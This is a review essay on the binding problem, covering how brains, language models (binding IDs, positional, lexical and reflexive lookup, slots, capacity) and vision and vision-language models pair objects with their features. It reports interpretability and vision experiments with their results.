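Yu and Lau (2023), in *The Binding Problem 2.0*, argue that researchers should study binding in vision and in language together. Their example is a person who sees a yellow cat and hears a companion say "this cat is naughty". The person has to attach yellow, from vision, and naughty, from language, to the same cat. Vision scientists and linguists have each proposed temporary pointers to individual things, such as object files in vision and records of the people and things under discussion in language. Yu and Lau call all these pointers indexicals. An indexical has no content of its own and only links the features that belong to one thing, much like the labels that language models attach to entities.

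They leave open whether the yellow cat has one indexical for both kinds of feature or a separate one for each. They also treat the neural basis of indexicals as unknown. An indexical could be a group of neurons with temporary links to the neurons for each feature, or it could be only synchronous firing among the feature neurons. Scalp recordings and fMRI cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a test would need precise timing and location at once.

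Yu and Lau also criticise some role-filler models for confusing a kind of thing with a particular instance of it. If "the cat chased the mouse" binds the chaser role to the concept CAT, the code leaves out which particular cat did the chasing, a serious omission if the story has two cats. The problem comes from the choice of filler, not the binding operation. Plate's vector for Mark already includes a random component unique to Mark, which works much like an indexical, and the vectors for two cats could differ in the same way.

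As Yu and Lau recognise, the main reason to expect vision and language to solve the binding problem differently is location. In Schneegans and Bays's experiments, people seemed to link an object's colour to its orientation through the place where both had appeared. "John loves Mary" has no such place linking each name to its role. Position in the sentence isn't enough, because "Mary is loved by John" reverses the names but keeps the roles. A listener has to work out the pairing from grammar, which is a different task from matching two maps of the visual field.

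Roles also have a structure that colours and shapes lack. An object can be both red and square, and the order of those properties doesn't matter. But "John loves Mary" means something different from "Mary loves John", and a whole relation can fill a role in another, as in "Sally knows that John loves Mary". Vision also has to represent asymmetric relations, such as a cup on a book rather than a book on a cup, so this difference in structure is more between features and relations than between vision and language.

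The timing may also differ. Ding, Ten Oever and Martin (2024), who study how people link a pronoun to the thing it refers to, cite converging evidence that brain activity at 1 to 3 cycles a second contributes to integration during sentence processing. Each of these cycles lasts between a third of a second and a second, at least twelve times as long as Shastri's. But the slow activity might reflect the pace at which phrases arrive, while some faster process pairs roles with fillers.

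In a review, Feldman classed visual feature binding and the binding of words in a sentence as separate problems. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* agrees that it is sensible to distinguish them, but denies that Feldman's treatment reduced the confusion. The positions are easier to reconcile if determining a pairing and storing it are different tasks. Vision could use location to determine which colour goes with which shape, and language could use grammar to determine who loves whom, but both could store the result with the same indexicals.

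Studying people with brain damage could help test whether perceptual and conceptual binding share a store, and Yu and Lau call for comparing people's difficulties with the two kinds of binding. If patients such as R.M., who exchanged the colours of letters, also confused who did what to whom in spoken sentences, a shared store would become more likely. If they understood sentences normally, there could still be a shared store, because the damage might have spared it and affected only the use of location. Testing healthy people on both kinds of binding at once would also help. If a shared store holds about four things, people should remember fewer coloured shapes while also remembering four people and their roles, although competition for attention could produce the same loss.

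## How language models link entities to their attributes

A language model that reads "Mary loves John" also has to keep track of who loves whom. Researchers can read and change every number inside an open model, so they can test explanations of binding more directly than they can in a brain.

### Tokens and attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which keep a separate vector, or list of numbers, for each token and update it in a series of layers. In the last layer, the vector at the final token determines which token the model predicts next.

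In each layer, components called attention heads add information from earlier tokens to a token's vector. A head computes three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, it compares that token's query *q* with the key *k*<sub>*i*</sub> of every token so far and gives token *i* the weight

*w*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(*q*·*k*<sub>*i*</sub>/√*d*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*q*·*k*<sub>*j*</sub>/√*d*)

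where *d* is the length of the keys, and *q*·*k*<sub>*i*</sub> is larger when the query and key match better. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. If two tokens have scaled match scores of 4 and 0, their weights are 98% and 2%, so the head works much like a lookup that returns whatever is stored under the matching key.

Attention in language models has little in common with attention in psychology beyond the name. Many attention heads look up information at every token in parallel, so the model has no single focus that must move from one object to the next.

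Separate vectors also change the binding problem. After "the square is red, the circle is blue", the model still has one vector for "red" and another for "blue", so the features aren't merged as they were in the four units. But to answer a question about the circle's colour, the model has to retrieve "blue" and not "red", and the word "blue" doesn't itself indicate a circle. Some layer must first have added information that links "blue" with "circle".

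To find the information that links entities to their attributes, researchers run a model on two texts and copy a vector from one run into the same place in the other. If the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts, the vector carries the information the hypothesis describes, and the model uses it. A probe, a small model trained to read information from a network's activity, shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it.

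### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt used this method on short texts about where people live. If a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, a model asked for Bob's city should answer Bangkok. Most of their experiments used texts about two people and LLaMA-30b, an open model with about 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

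Feng and Steinhardt first replaced the vectors at "France" with those at the first country in another text. If that country was Japan, for example, the model then favoured Tokyo for Alice and still favoured Bangkok for Bob. The new vectors therefore carried both the country and a link to the first person, whoever that was. Next, they changed the model's position information so that the two people's vectors swapped places in the text. The answers hardly changed, so the link did not depend on where the vectors were.

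They concluded that the model gives each pair an abstract label, or binding ID, and adds it to the vectors of both the person and the country. For a country *a* in pair *k*, the vector is

*f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*)

where *f*(*a*) represents the country and *b*(*k*) is the label. People have a corresponding set of labels. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the country whose label matches hers.

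If this is right, researchers should be able to swap the labels without changing the names or countries. Feng and Steinhardt estimated *b*(1) − *b*(0), the difference between the second and first labels, by averaging over 500 texts. They added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, then did the same for people.

| Labels exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
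|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The model scored near zero, which means that it consistently gave the other person's city. If it had only lost the pairings, it would have been right about half the time. Swapping both sets of labels restored the original pairings, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Labels also carried over between tasks. In texts with three people, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, labels estimated from the same task gave 88% and labels estimated from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71%. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every large enough model of the two families they tested. One question-answering task, however, relied on a different mechanism, which tied the attribute directly to the entity.

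The labels record the order in which the pairs appear. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave models texts that placed seven objects in seven boxes, for example coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They found a direction in vector space along which the boxes lined up from first to last. Shifting Box Z's vector one step in this direction made Llama 2 answer that the box contained the stone, and shifting it two steps made it answer that the box contained the map. Some steps repeated or skipped an item, as would be expected if each label covers a range of values. This is compatible with the earlier finding about position, because the order of the pairs determines the label, but changing the vector's position in the text afterwards doesn't change the label.

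Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, showed that larger models, with up to 405 billion parameters, use such a label. In one story, two people fill containers with beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the people and containers and changes the drinks, so that the correct answer, tea, is the first drink mentioned. When the researchers copied the final token's vector from the second story into the first between layers 34 and 52, the 70-billion-parameter model answered beer, which is wrong for both stories. At that stage the vector held only a pointer to the first drink, which the model used to retrieve beer from the first story. When they copied the vector after layer 56, the model answered tea, so by then the vector held the drink itself.

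### Three ways of finding the right entity

An order label works well with two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested whether it also works with as many as 20 pairs, and found that models use two other mechanisms alongside it.

Suppose the text is "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". Asked who loves pie, a model using the positional mechanism locates pie in the second clause and retrieves the person from that clause. Asked what Ann loves, a model using the lexical mechanism retrieves the food whose vector contains a link to the word "Ann".

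The model can't use the lexical mechanism to answer "Who loves pie?", because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model computes the vector at "Ann" before it reaches "pie", so that vector can't contain a link to pie. In the third mechanism, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call reflexive, the model instead stores a pointer to "Ann" in the vector at "pie". When "pie" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it to "Ann".

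To tell the three mechanisms apart, the researchers designed pairs of texts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. The first text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. The second is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Ann loves. They copied the final token's vector from the second run into the first, just before the model would retrieve the food.

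| Mechanism | What the copied vector contains | Predicted answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| No effect of copying | | Tea |

"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second text, so the copied vector might have held the answer itself instead of a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed Ann's food in the second text to cod, which doesn't appear in the first. Copying the vector no longer produced the second text's answer, as expected if the vector is a pointer, because the first text has no cod to point to. Copying one layer later did produce "cod", so the model could name a food missing from the first text.

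They tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two did all ten. With 20 groups of entities, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost alone for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of answers for middle groups. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right position, so the order signal had blurred rather than disappeared. For middle groups, models relied more on the lexical mechanism if the answer came last in its group and on the reflexive mechanism if it came first.

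Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula. If the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups *P*, *L* and *R*, the score of group *i* is

*Y*<sub>*i*</sub> = *w*<sub>pos</sub> *N*(*i*; *P*, *σ*<sub>*P*</sub>²) + *w*<sub>lex</sub>(*L*)[*i* = *L*] + *w*<sub>ref</sub>(*R*)[*i* = *R*]

The first term is a bell curve centred on *P*, whose width *σ*<sub>*P*</sub> depends on the position. The brackets equal 1 when the condition inside them holds and 0 otherwise, so each of the other two mechanisms raises the score of a single group. The researchers copied vectors 150 times for each of the 20³ = 8,000 combinations of *P*, *L* and *R*, or 1.2 million times in all. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and tested it on others.

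The table shows how closely the formula matched the probabilities that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model gave to the 20 groups in a task about musicians. A score of 1 means the probabilities were identical.

| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
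| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the first row as 95% agreement. This figure measures the similarity between average probabilities, not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts, and even equal probabilities score about 0.5. Comparing the rows is more informative. Exact position alone does worse than equal probabilities because it assigns all the probability to one group.

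The same mechanisms appeared when the researchers put filler sentences between the groups. But as the filler grew to 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the order signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. This may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found both order and identity signals inside attention heads. In texts with nine objects in nine boxes, order took up two or three dimensions of the match between queries and keys, and the object's identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either signal between two boxes moved some of the attention from one box to the other, and swapping both moved most of it.

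### Two entities at one token

All three mechanisms depend on different pairs having different tokens. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether a single token can carry information about two entities. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters, with four sentences per character. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They then trained a probe to recover every character's trait from the activity of Qwen3-32B, an open model, at the end of each sentence.

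A probe that read characters' traits from the language model's activity could learn several ways of reading the same trait, called slots. Its accuracy, averaged over all the characters described so far, rose from 29.7% with one slot to 47.0% with two. One slot specialised in the current character and the other in the previous one. They read from nearly unrelated directions in the model's activity, with a correlation of 0.11 between their weights. The vectors in Bob's description could therefore represent Bob as cool and Alice, the previous character, as tall without mixing up their traits.

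The model used the previous-character slot for only some questions. When Bogdan and Lindsey changed the information about Alice at Bob's tokens, the model changed its answer about who came after Alice. Steering the slot towards a conflicting trait also made the model more likely to report that neighbouring characters had opposite traits. But changing the slot had almost no effect when the researchers asked whether anyone was tall or what the tall character was called. For those questions, the model used Alice's own tokens. The probe could have answered them from Bob's tokens, so the information was present there but the model didn't use it.

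A sentence can also require the model to represent two pairings at one word. Bogdan and Lindsey used prompts like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." By the time the model reaches either "food" or "drinks", it has read about Alice, Bob, preparing and consuming. If the vector at each word only summed these four items, both words would receive the same information.

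Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing which item went with a given person and action. Much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, also often made errors. A model could score 75% without solving the task, by getting one pairing per word right and guessing the other. Most models were nearly perfect when each pairing had its own sentence. All did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each person's name can hold one pairing.

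Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models from late 2025, mostly succeeded on the original sentences. Older closed models such as GPT-4o struggled, so the difference isn't simply between open and closed models. Bogdan and Lindsey could see only the two newer models' answers, not their internal activity. They suggest that these models may store each person and action as a combination, use separate slots that they can query, or spread the pairings over neighbouring tokens. The test required an immediate answer, but a model that reasons in writing first can split the sentence into simpler ones and give each pairing its own tokens, so the failure may matter less in ordinary use, even for weaker models.

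### How many pairs a model can hold

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many pairings a model can recall at once. The prompts listed people or things, each with its own task, and ended with a question about the task of one of them. In some tests, random tokens came between the list and the question. The paper defined capacity as the number of pairs at which accuracy falls halfway from its level with one pair to chance.

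In models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly in proportion to *N*<sup>0.82</sup>, where *N* is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size would multiply its capacity by about 1.8. The fit explains 73% of the variation but is based on only 11 models from four families, and the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.25.

Capacity appeared to depend on training recipe as well as model size. A coarser test of 30 open models with up to 12 billion parameters found capacities from 3 to 24 pairs, after excluding one model that couldn't recall a single pair. The median was 3 for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. In the older Pythia family, capacity stayed between 3 and 6 as the models grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose with size from 3 to 10 to 24, then fell to 16 in the largest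 model tested. Among models of up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers found no recipe effect after accounting for size, but only three models in that analysis had newer recipes.

These numbers don't set a limit for frontier models. None of the models tested had more than 12 billion parameters, and the coarser test could measure at most 24 pairs.

Low recall also doesn't show that the model has failed to store a pairing. Suppose it stores the pairing with probability *s* and, if so, finds it with probability *a*. Ignoring guesses, it answers correctly with probability *sa*, so a score of 50% could mean that it stored every pairing and found half of them, or that it stored only half and found all of those. The same ambiguity appears when random tokens are added before the question. With 256 of them, the typical model's capacity fell by almost half when measured against its original accuracy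 on a single pair. But much of this fall came from a drop in accuracy even with one pair, and capacity hardly changed when measured against that lower accuracy.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether overlap between the vectors for different entities could explain models' errors. Overlap added almost nothing to their predictions of which questions a model would get wrong once they knew a pair's position in the list. Position alone predicted errors with some success, which is consistent with the blurred order signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found. Those earlier results would also suggest that recall improves again at the end of the list, but recall was best for early pairs and did not recover, perhaps because of the random tokens. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses the same kind of task to study how to detect and repair such errors.

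### How these mechanisms emerge in training

Nobody designs binding IDs into a language model, so they must come from training. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) tracked how variable binding develops during training in a small transformer with 37.8 million parameters. The model was given 17-line programs in which each variable received a number or the value of another variable. For example, given *k* = 2, *j* = *k* and *w* = *j*, it had to output 2 as the value of *w*.

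At first the model learned only to answer with a number, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% as it came to favour numbers from the first two lines, where the answer often was. Much later it learned to follow the chain of variables, and its accuracy exceeded 99%. It still kept the shortcut: when the answer was in the first line, it often sent that number straight to the end, and it overrode this only when necessary.

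Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the training data and the architecture. In their main task, the network received a pattern such as ABA or ABB in arbitrary tokens and had to complete a new example by the same rule. To measure how much a network used an abstract code for the rule, they replaced its average activity for one rule with its average activity for the other. They then calculated the flip rate, which is the proportion of answers that followed the other rule after this change.

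With 200 different training examples, the flip rate was near 0%, and with 100,000 it was 100%. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the flip rate was 5% with two rules and 95% with ten. With small vocabularies, networks could first solve the task another way and develop the abstract code only after much longer training. They also used a shortcut when each token always had the same role in training. In that case, the flip rate fell from 98% to almost 0%, although the networks still did well on new examples that kept those roles.

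A second task tested binding directly. Given a sequence like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", but with arbitrary tokens in place of the words, the model had to answer "tall". The flip rate for binding IDs was 100% when any token could be an entity or an attribute, but 44% when each token could be only one or the other. With a vocabulary of five tokens, it was 23%. Ordinary language resembles the 44% condition in that names are nearly always entities and adjectives nearly always attributes. Large models develop binding IDs anyway, so other kinds of variety in their training text may make up for this.

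A plain feedforward network with no attention also reached a flip rate of 100% on both tasks, though it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer to reach full accuracy on the pattern task. Li and Webb conclude that the main driver is diverse data rather than architecture. The evidence on binding covers only two pairs in fixed places, and the feedforward network received each token through its own set of inputs, so it could always tell the first pair from the second. The experiment doesn't show that it could bind many pairs scattered through a text, and Li and Webb say it is still unknown how such networks implement the mechanism.

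The kind of training data may also affect which mechanism a model mainly uses. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that training on images moved a model from retrieving items by position to retrieving them by content.

### Comparison with role-filler codes and object files

Binding IDs resemble role-filler codes in that the same vector for France can combine with any label. But the model adds the label to the word's vector, whereas a tensor product multiplies them. Addition works only because each token keeps its own vector. If the model added up the vectors for Alice, France, Bob and Thailand with their labels, the total would be the same whichever country belonged to Alice, but a sum of tensor products would differ.

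Attention itself comes closer to a role-filler code. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Attention as Binding*, treats queries and keys as roles, values as fillers, and the lookup as an approximate form of unbinding. The mathematics supports this comparison, because if a head used raw match scores as its weights, its output would be Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*q*·*k*<sub>*i*</sub>)*v*<sub>*i*</sub>, which is exactly the result of unbinding with *q* from a sum of tensor products of keys *k*<sub>*i*</sub> and values *v*<sub>*i*</sub>. A transformer keeps all the keys and values separately, so it doesn't have to compress everything into that sum. It therefore avoids much of the interference in Plate's fixed-size codes, but its memory grows with the length of the text. Dhayalkar's account is an interpretation of how transformers work, not evidence that they learn roles such as lover and loved. An order label records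 that Alice and France belong together but not how they are related.

Like object files and Yu and Lau's indexicals, the labels link features without describing the object. When models confuse entities, they often pick one from a neighbouring group, much as people swap the features of nearby objects in memory. Order in a text may therefore play a role similar to that of location in vision. But any code in which neighbouring labels are similar would produce such errors, so the errors don't show that models and people use the same mechanism.

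A larger difference is that an object file stays with its object, while a language model leaves information at the tokens where it appeared. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes tests in which two entities each had two colours. At one entity's token, a probe could identify that entity's colours only slightly better than the other's, and the advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The models, from the Qwen and Pythia families, looked the colours up again when needed instead of keeping a lasting record of them. Similarly, *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports that after the contents of two boxes trade places, a model works out the new pairing for the box it is asked about only when it has to answer.

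## What vision models and vision-language models bind and what they confuse

A language model receives text already divided into words, so "red" and "square" have separate tokens. An image has no such divisions. Many vision models cut it into a grid of small squares, called patches, and compute a vector for each one. One object can cover dozens of patches, and one patch can contain parts of two objects. The model therefore has to identify which patches show the same object as well as which colour goes with which shape.

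In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argued that ordinary neural networks have no general way to bind features into objects, and that this is the root cause of their poor generalisation. Training fixes the connections along which information flows, so a network can't easily regroup its features for each new scene. Greff and colleagues wanted networks that separate raw input into objects, keep each object's features separate from those of other objects in their internal representations, and combine the objects in new inferences.

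### Slot attention

The best known network component built for this purpose is slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It uses a small number of vectors, called slots, each of which can come to represent one object. A convolutional network first computes a feature vector for each location in the image, including information about its position. The slots start with random values and then compete for the locations. If location *i* has key *k*<sub>*i*</sub> and slot *j* has query *q*<sub>*j*</sub>, the slot's share of that location is

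*a*<sub>*ij*</sub> = exp(*k*<sub>*i*</sub>·*q*<sub>*j*</sub>/√*D*) / Σ<sub>*l*</sub> exp(*k*<sub>*i*</sub>·*q*<sub>*l*</sub>/√*D*)

where *D* is the length of the keys and the sum runs over all the slots. In a language model, a query's weights add up to 1 over the tokens, so any number of queries can attend to the same token. Here the shares of each location add up to 1 over the slots, so one slot can gain a location only if the others lose it. Each slot then averages the information from all locations, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network uses the average to update the slot. The process usually repeats three times.

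A simplified example shows how the slots separate. Half the locations are red, coded (1, 0), and half are blue, coded (0, 1). Two slots start at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The match score is five times the product of the slot and the location, and each slot takes on its weighted average after each round. The first slot gets 73% of each red location in the first round, 91% in the second and 98% in the third, while the second slot gets the same shares of each blue location. The slots start at random values because two slots with identical starting values would receive identical updates and never separate.

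A slot that takes over the red square's locations collects the square's color, shape and position together, so these features stay paired when later stages receive only the slots. Locatello and colleagues compare slots to object files because all slots have the same format and any slot can hold any object. No slot is reserved for red squares, so the method doesn't need a separate slot for every combination of features.

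Training needs no labels. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask marking the pixels that slot accounts for. The network combines the pictures and learns to make the result match the original image. On a scale where 0 is a random grouping and 100 is a perfect one, the masks scored 98.8 in scenes with up to six simple 3D objects and 91.3 in scenes with flat coloured shapes. A network with ordinary layers in place of slot attention scored about 60 on both. When given extra slots, the network trained on scenes with up to six objects also worked well on scenes with up to ten.

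Colour helped with the flat shapes, since the score was only 69.4 for white shapes on a black background. It was not essential for the 3D objects, where a greyscale version scored 98.5. On images of Tetris-like blocks, one of five training runs cut the picture into stripes instead of objects. Locatello and colleagues also expected trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures.

These scores measure segmentation and don't show whether a slot contains the right colour and shape. In another test, the network had to list every object's properties, and an answer counted as correct only if its shape, material, colour and size all matched the same object. Slot attention did at least as well as the earlier method designed for that task.

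### Slots compared with ordinary vision models

Later slot methods work better on photographs because they reconstruct a pretrained vision model's features instead of the pixels. But general segmentation models, which learn from example outlines, separate objects much more accurately. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, using images with 11 to 23 objects. On a measure of how well each mask fits its object, the best slot method scored 29.9, while two segmentation models scored 63.8 and 69.7 without training on such images.

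Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the goal of representing objects separately has largely been achieved, since a program can cut out each object and pass it through an ordinary vision model on its own. This avoids binding errors in the same way as attending to one place at a time. However, a model given only a cropped object has no information about what was next to it. Choosing which cut-out matters for a task also remains difficult.

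Slots might still help a system handle new combinations of familiar features. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to answer questions about computer-generated scenes and tested them on objects whose combinations of properties had never appeared in training. The answering network received either 256 patch vectors from the vision model DINOv2 or seven slots computed from them. The harder versions of the task included fewer combinations in training. In one set of scenes, where objects varied in shape, size and material, the percentages of correct answers were:

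| Answering network | Input | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | Patches | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| 2 layers | Slots | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| 5 layers | Patches | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| 5 layers | Slots | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots generalise better than patches when training data, variety or computing power is limited. With the larger answering network, though, the advantage almost disappears, and in the other two sets of scenes slots ranged from 3.5 points worse than patches to 0.4 points better. Slots seem to do some of the grouping in advance, which matters less if the answering network is large enough to do it itself.

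Plain patches outperformed slots on photographs in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026). Captions based on patches scored 104.1 for similarity to human captions, compared with 100.2 for the best slot model. Accuracy on questions about images was 49.3% with patches and 48.6% with slots. Some models also had slots for object parts, but these located only about 2% of the parts that people had marked. One reason may be that reconstruction doesn't determine the right level of detail, since a network can reproduce a chair equally well from one slot or from separate slots for its back, seat and legs. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues therefore regard slots as a helpful built-in bias towards objects, but not as a complete vision model. They suggest that training with language or video could help determine which groupings are meaningful.

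### Errors when objects share features

Most systems that answer questions about images have no slots. A vision-language model passes patch vectors from a vision model to a language model, and any binding it does is learned in training. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on tasks from the psychology of attention.

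In a search task, the four models had to decide whether a target was present among 4 to 50 distractors. They always detected a green circle among red circles. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects grew. People show a similar pattern when they have to answer too quickly to attend to each object in turn.

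Another task tested binding more directly by asking the models to list every object in a scene. Campbell and colleagues counted the feature triplets in each image, which are sets of three objects where one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that confuses their features might report a yellow X. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets, even when the number of objects stayed the same.

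Imprecise lookup causes more errors when objects share features, even though sharing leaves fewer possible pairings. A model can find the shape of the only green object by looking wherever there is green, but if three objects are green, it needs another feature to choose among them.

The models also counted up to about five objects well, but were much less accurate with more. They did best when every object had a different colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between the objects' representations. But swapping features between identical objects changes nothing, so these errors come from failing to tell the objects apart rather than from giving one object's colour to another.

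Image generators have to bind in the opposite direction, producing a picture that preserves the prompt's pairing of colours with objects. Campbell and colleagues tested DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion Ultra, Parti and Muse, and had people check the images. The generators made more errors when the prompt described a scene with more feature triplets, as the question-answering models had. They usually produced the right number of animals or foods when asked for a few, but often failed with six or more. The triplet result is better evidence of binding errors like DALL·E 2's red zebra than the counting result is, because a picture can contain the wrong number of objects without mixing up their features.

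Newer models have replaced all of these systems. The experiments help explain how the errors arose, but they don't show what current leading models and image generators get wrong.

### Measuring binding information

A wrong answer from a vision-language model can mean either that the vision model failed to record which features belong together or that the language model failed to use that information. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how much of this information a vision model's representation contains.

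They describe each scene with two lists of 1s and 0s. The feature code *F* records whether each feature occurs anywhere in the scene, and the object code *O* records whether each combination of features occurs as an object. For a red square and a blue circle, *F* is (1, 1, 1, 1), as it was for the four units. If the possible objects are listed in the order red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle, *O* is (1, 0, 0, 1). If the objects swap colours, *F* stays the same but *O* becomes (0, 1, 1, 0).

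Let *Z* be the model's representation of the scene, and let *H* stand for uncertainty in bits. The total information that *Z* carries about the objects is

I(*O*;*Z*) = H(*O*) − H(*O*|*Z*)

which is the amount by which knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *O*. Some of that information only concerns which features are present. To leave it out, Huang and colleagues also calculate

I(*O*;*Z*|*F*) = H(*O*|*F*) − H(*O*|*Z*,*F*) = I(*O*;*Z*) − I(*F*;*Z*)

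The last step works because the object code determines the feature code. Suppose all four features are present and any number of the four possible objects may be in view. Seven object codes are then possible: two with two objects, four with three, and one with all four. If they are equally likely, H(*O*|*F*) is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. A representation that distinguished all seven would contain 2.8 bits of binding information, while one that recorded only the features would contain none.

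Researchers have to estimate H(*O*|*Z*) by training a probe to predict the object code from *Z*. The probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, can't be lower than the true uncertainty, so the method gives a lower bound on I(*O*;*Z*), which a better probe might raise. The estimate of I(*O*;*Z*|*F*) is the difference between two such estimates, so it could be too high or too low.

The main dataset had eight colours and eight shapes, which gave 64 possible objects. For each image, Huang and colleagues picked six colours and six shapes at random, then chose 18 of the 36 possible combinations so that every chosen colour and shape appeared. They placed the 18 objects at random without overlap. The test images used sets of features and objects that had not occurred in training. Specifying the objects in a test image took 39.9 bits, of which 7.0 were for the features and 32.9 for how they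 were combined.

They applied probes to DINOv2-Large, which produces a vector for each patch and a summary token for the whole image.

| Representation and probe | Information about objects | Share of 39.9 bits | Information beyond features | Share of 32.9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.3 bits | 0.8% |
| Summary token, quadratic | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 12.5 bits | 37.9% |
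| Summary token, deep network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 13.9 bits | 42.4% |
| All patches, attention | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 31.0 bits | 94.1% |

The summary token held about half of the information about the objects, while the full set of patches held nearly all of it. The linear probe, which only adds up weighted numbers, recovered almost no information about how features were combined. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply numbers together, did nearly as well as a much larger deep network. It lost only 2.4 bits when the researchers made it reuse the same colour weights for every shape and the same shape weights for every colour. The summary token therefore seems to encode many pairings as products of colour and shape, somewhat like a tensor product.

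The attention probe did well because it could select patches. When the target object was present, the patch with the highest weight almost always lay on it. Since the objects didn't overlap, a patch on the red square contained information about both red and square, and their shared location linked them. The probe could therefore score well even if the model hadn't formed a separate representation of each object.

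Pairings were harder to recover when objects hid one another. In scenes of 3D shapes, lowering the camera so that objects overlapped more reduced the share of binding information beyond features from 58.7% to 45.0%. These measurements combined the summary token with an average over all patches, so they don't show how much the individual patches lost.

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) reports a similar gap in another vision model, SigLIP. Each image contained one small target among 10 to 50 distractors, some with the target's colour and others with its shape. A probe had to name the target's colour and shape both before and after an edit that changed them. Probes that read a summary of the whole image got both answers right at most 3.5% of the time, close to the 2.8% expected from guessing.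 A probe that could select image patches scored 93.5%. Probes that read the summary were almost perfect when the target was alone.

Averaging explains much of the failure. If an object covers 4 of 576 patches, changing it moves the average of all the patches by only 4/576, or 0.7%, of the change in those four. Changes to the other objects affect the same average. But locating the target is not always enough. On pairs of questions about the colours of two similar objects in a photograph, a probe that used the question to select patches answered both correctly 17% of the time, and a probe given the target's exact location did so only 33% of the time.

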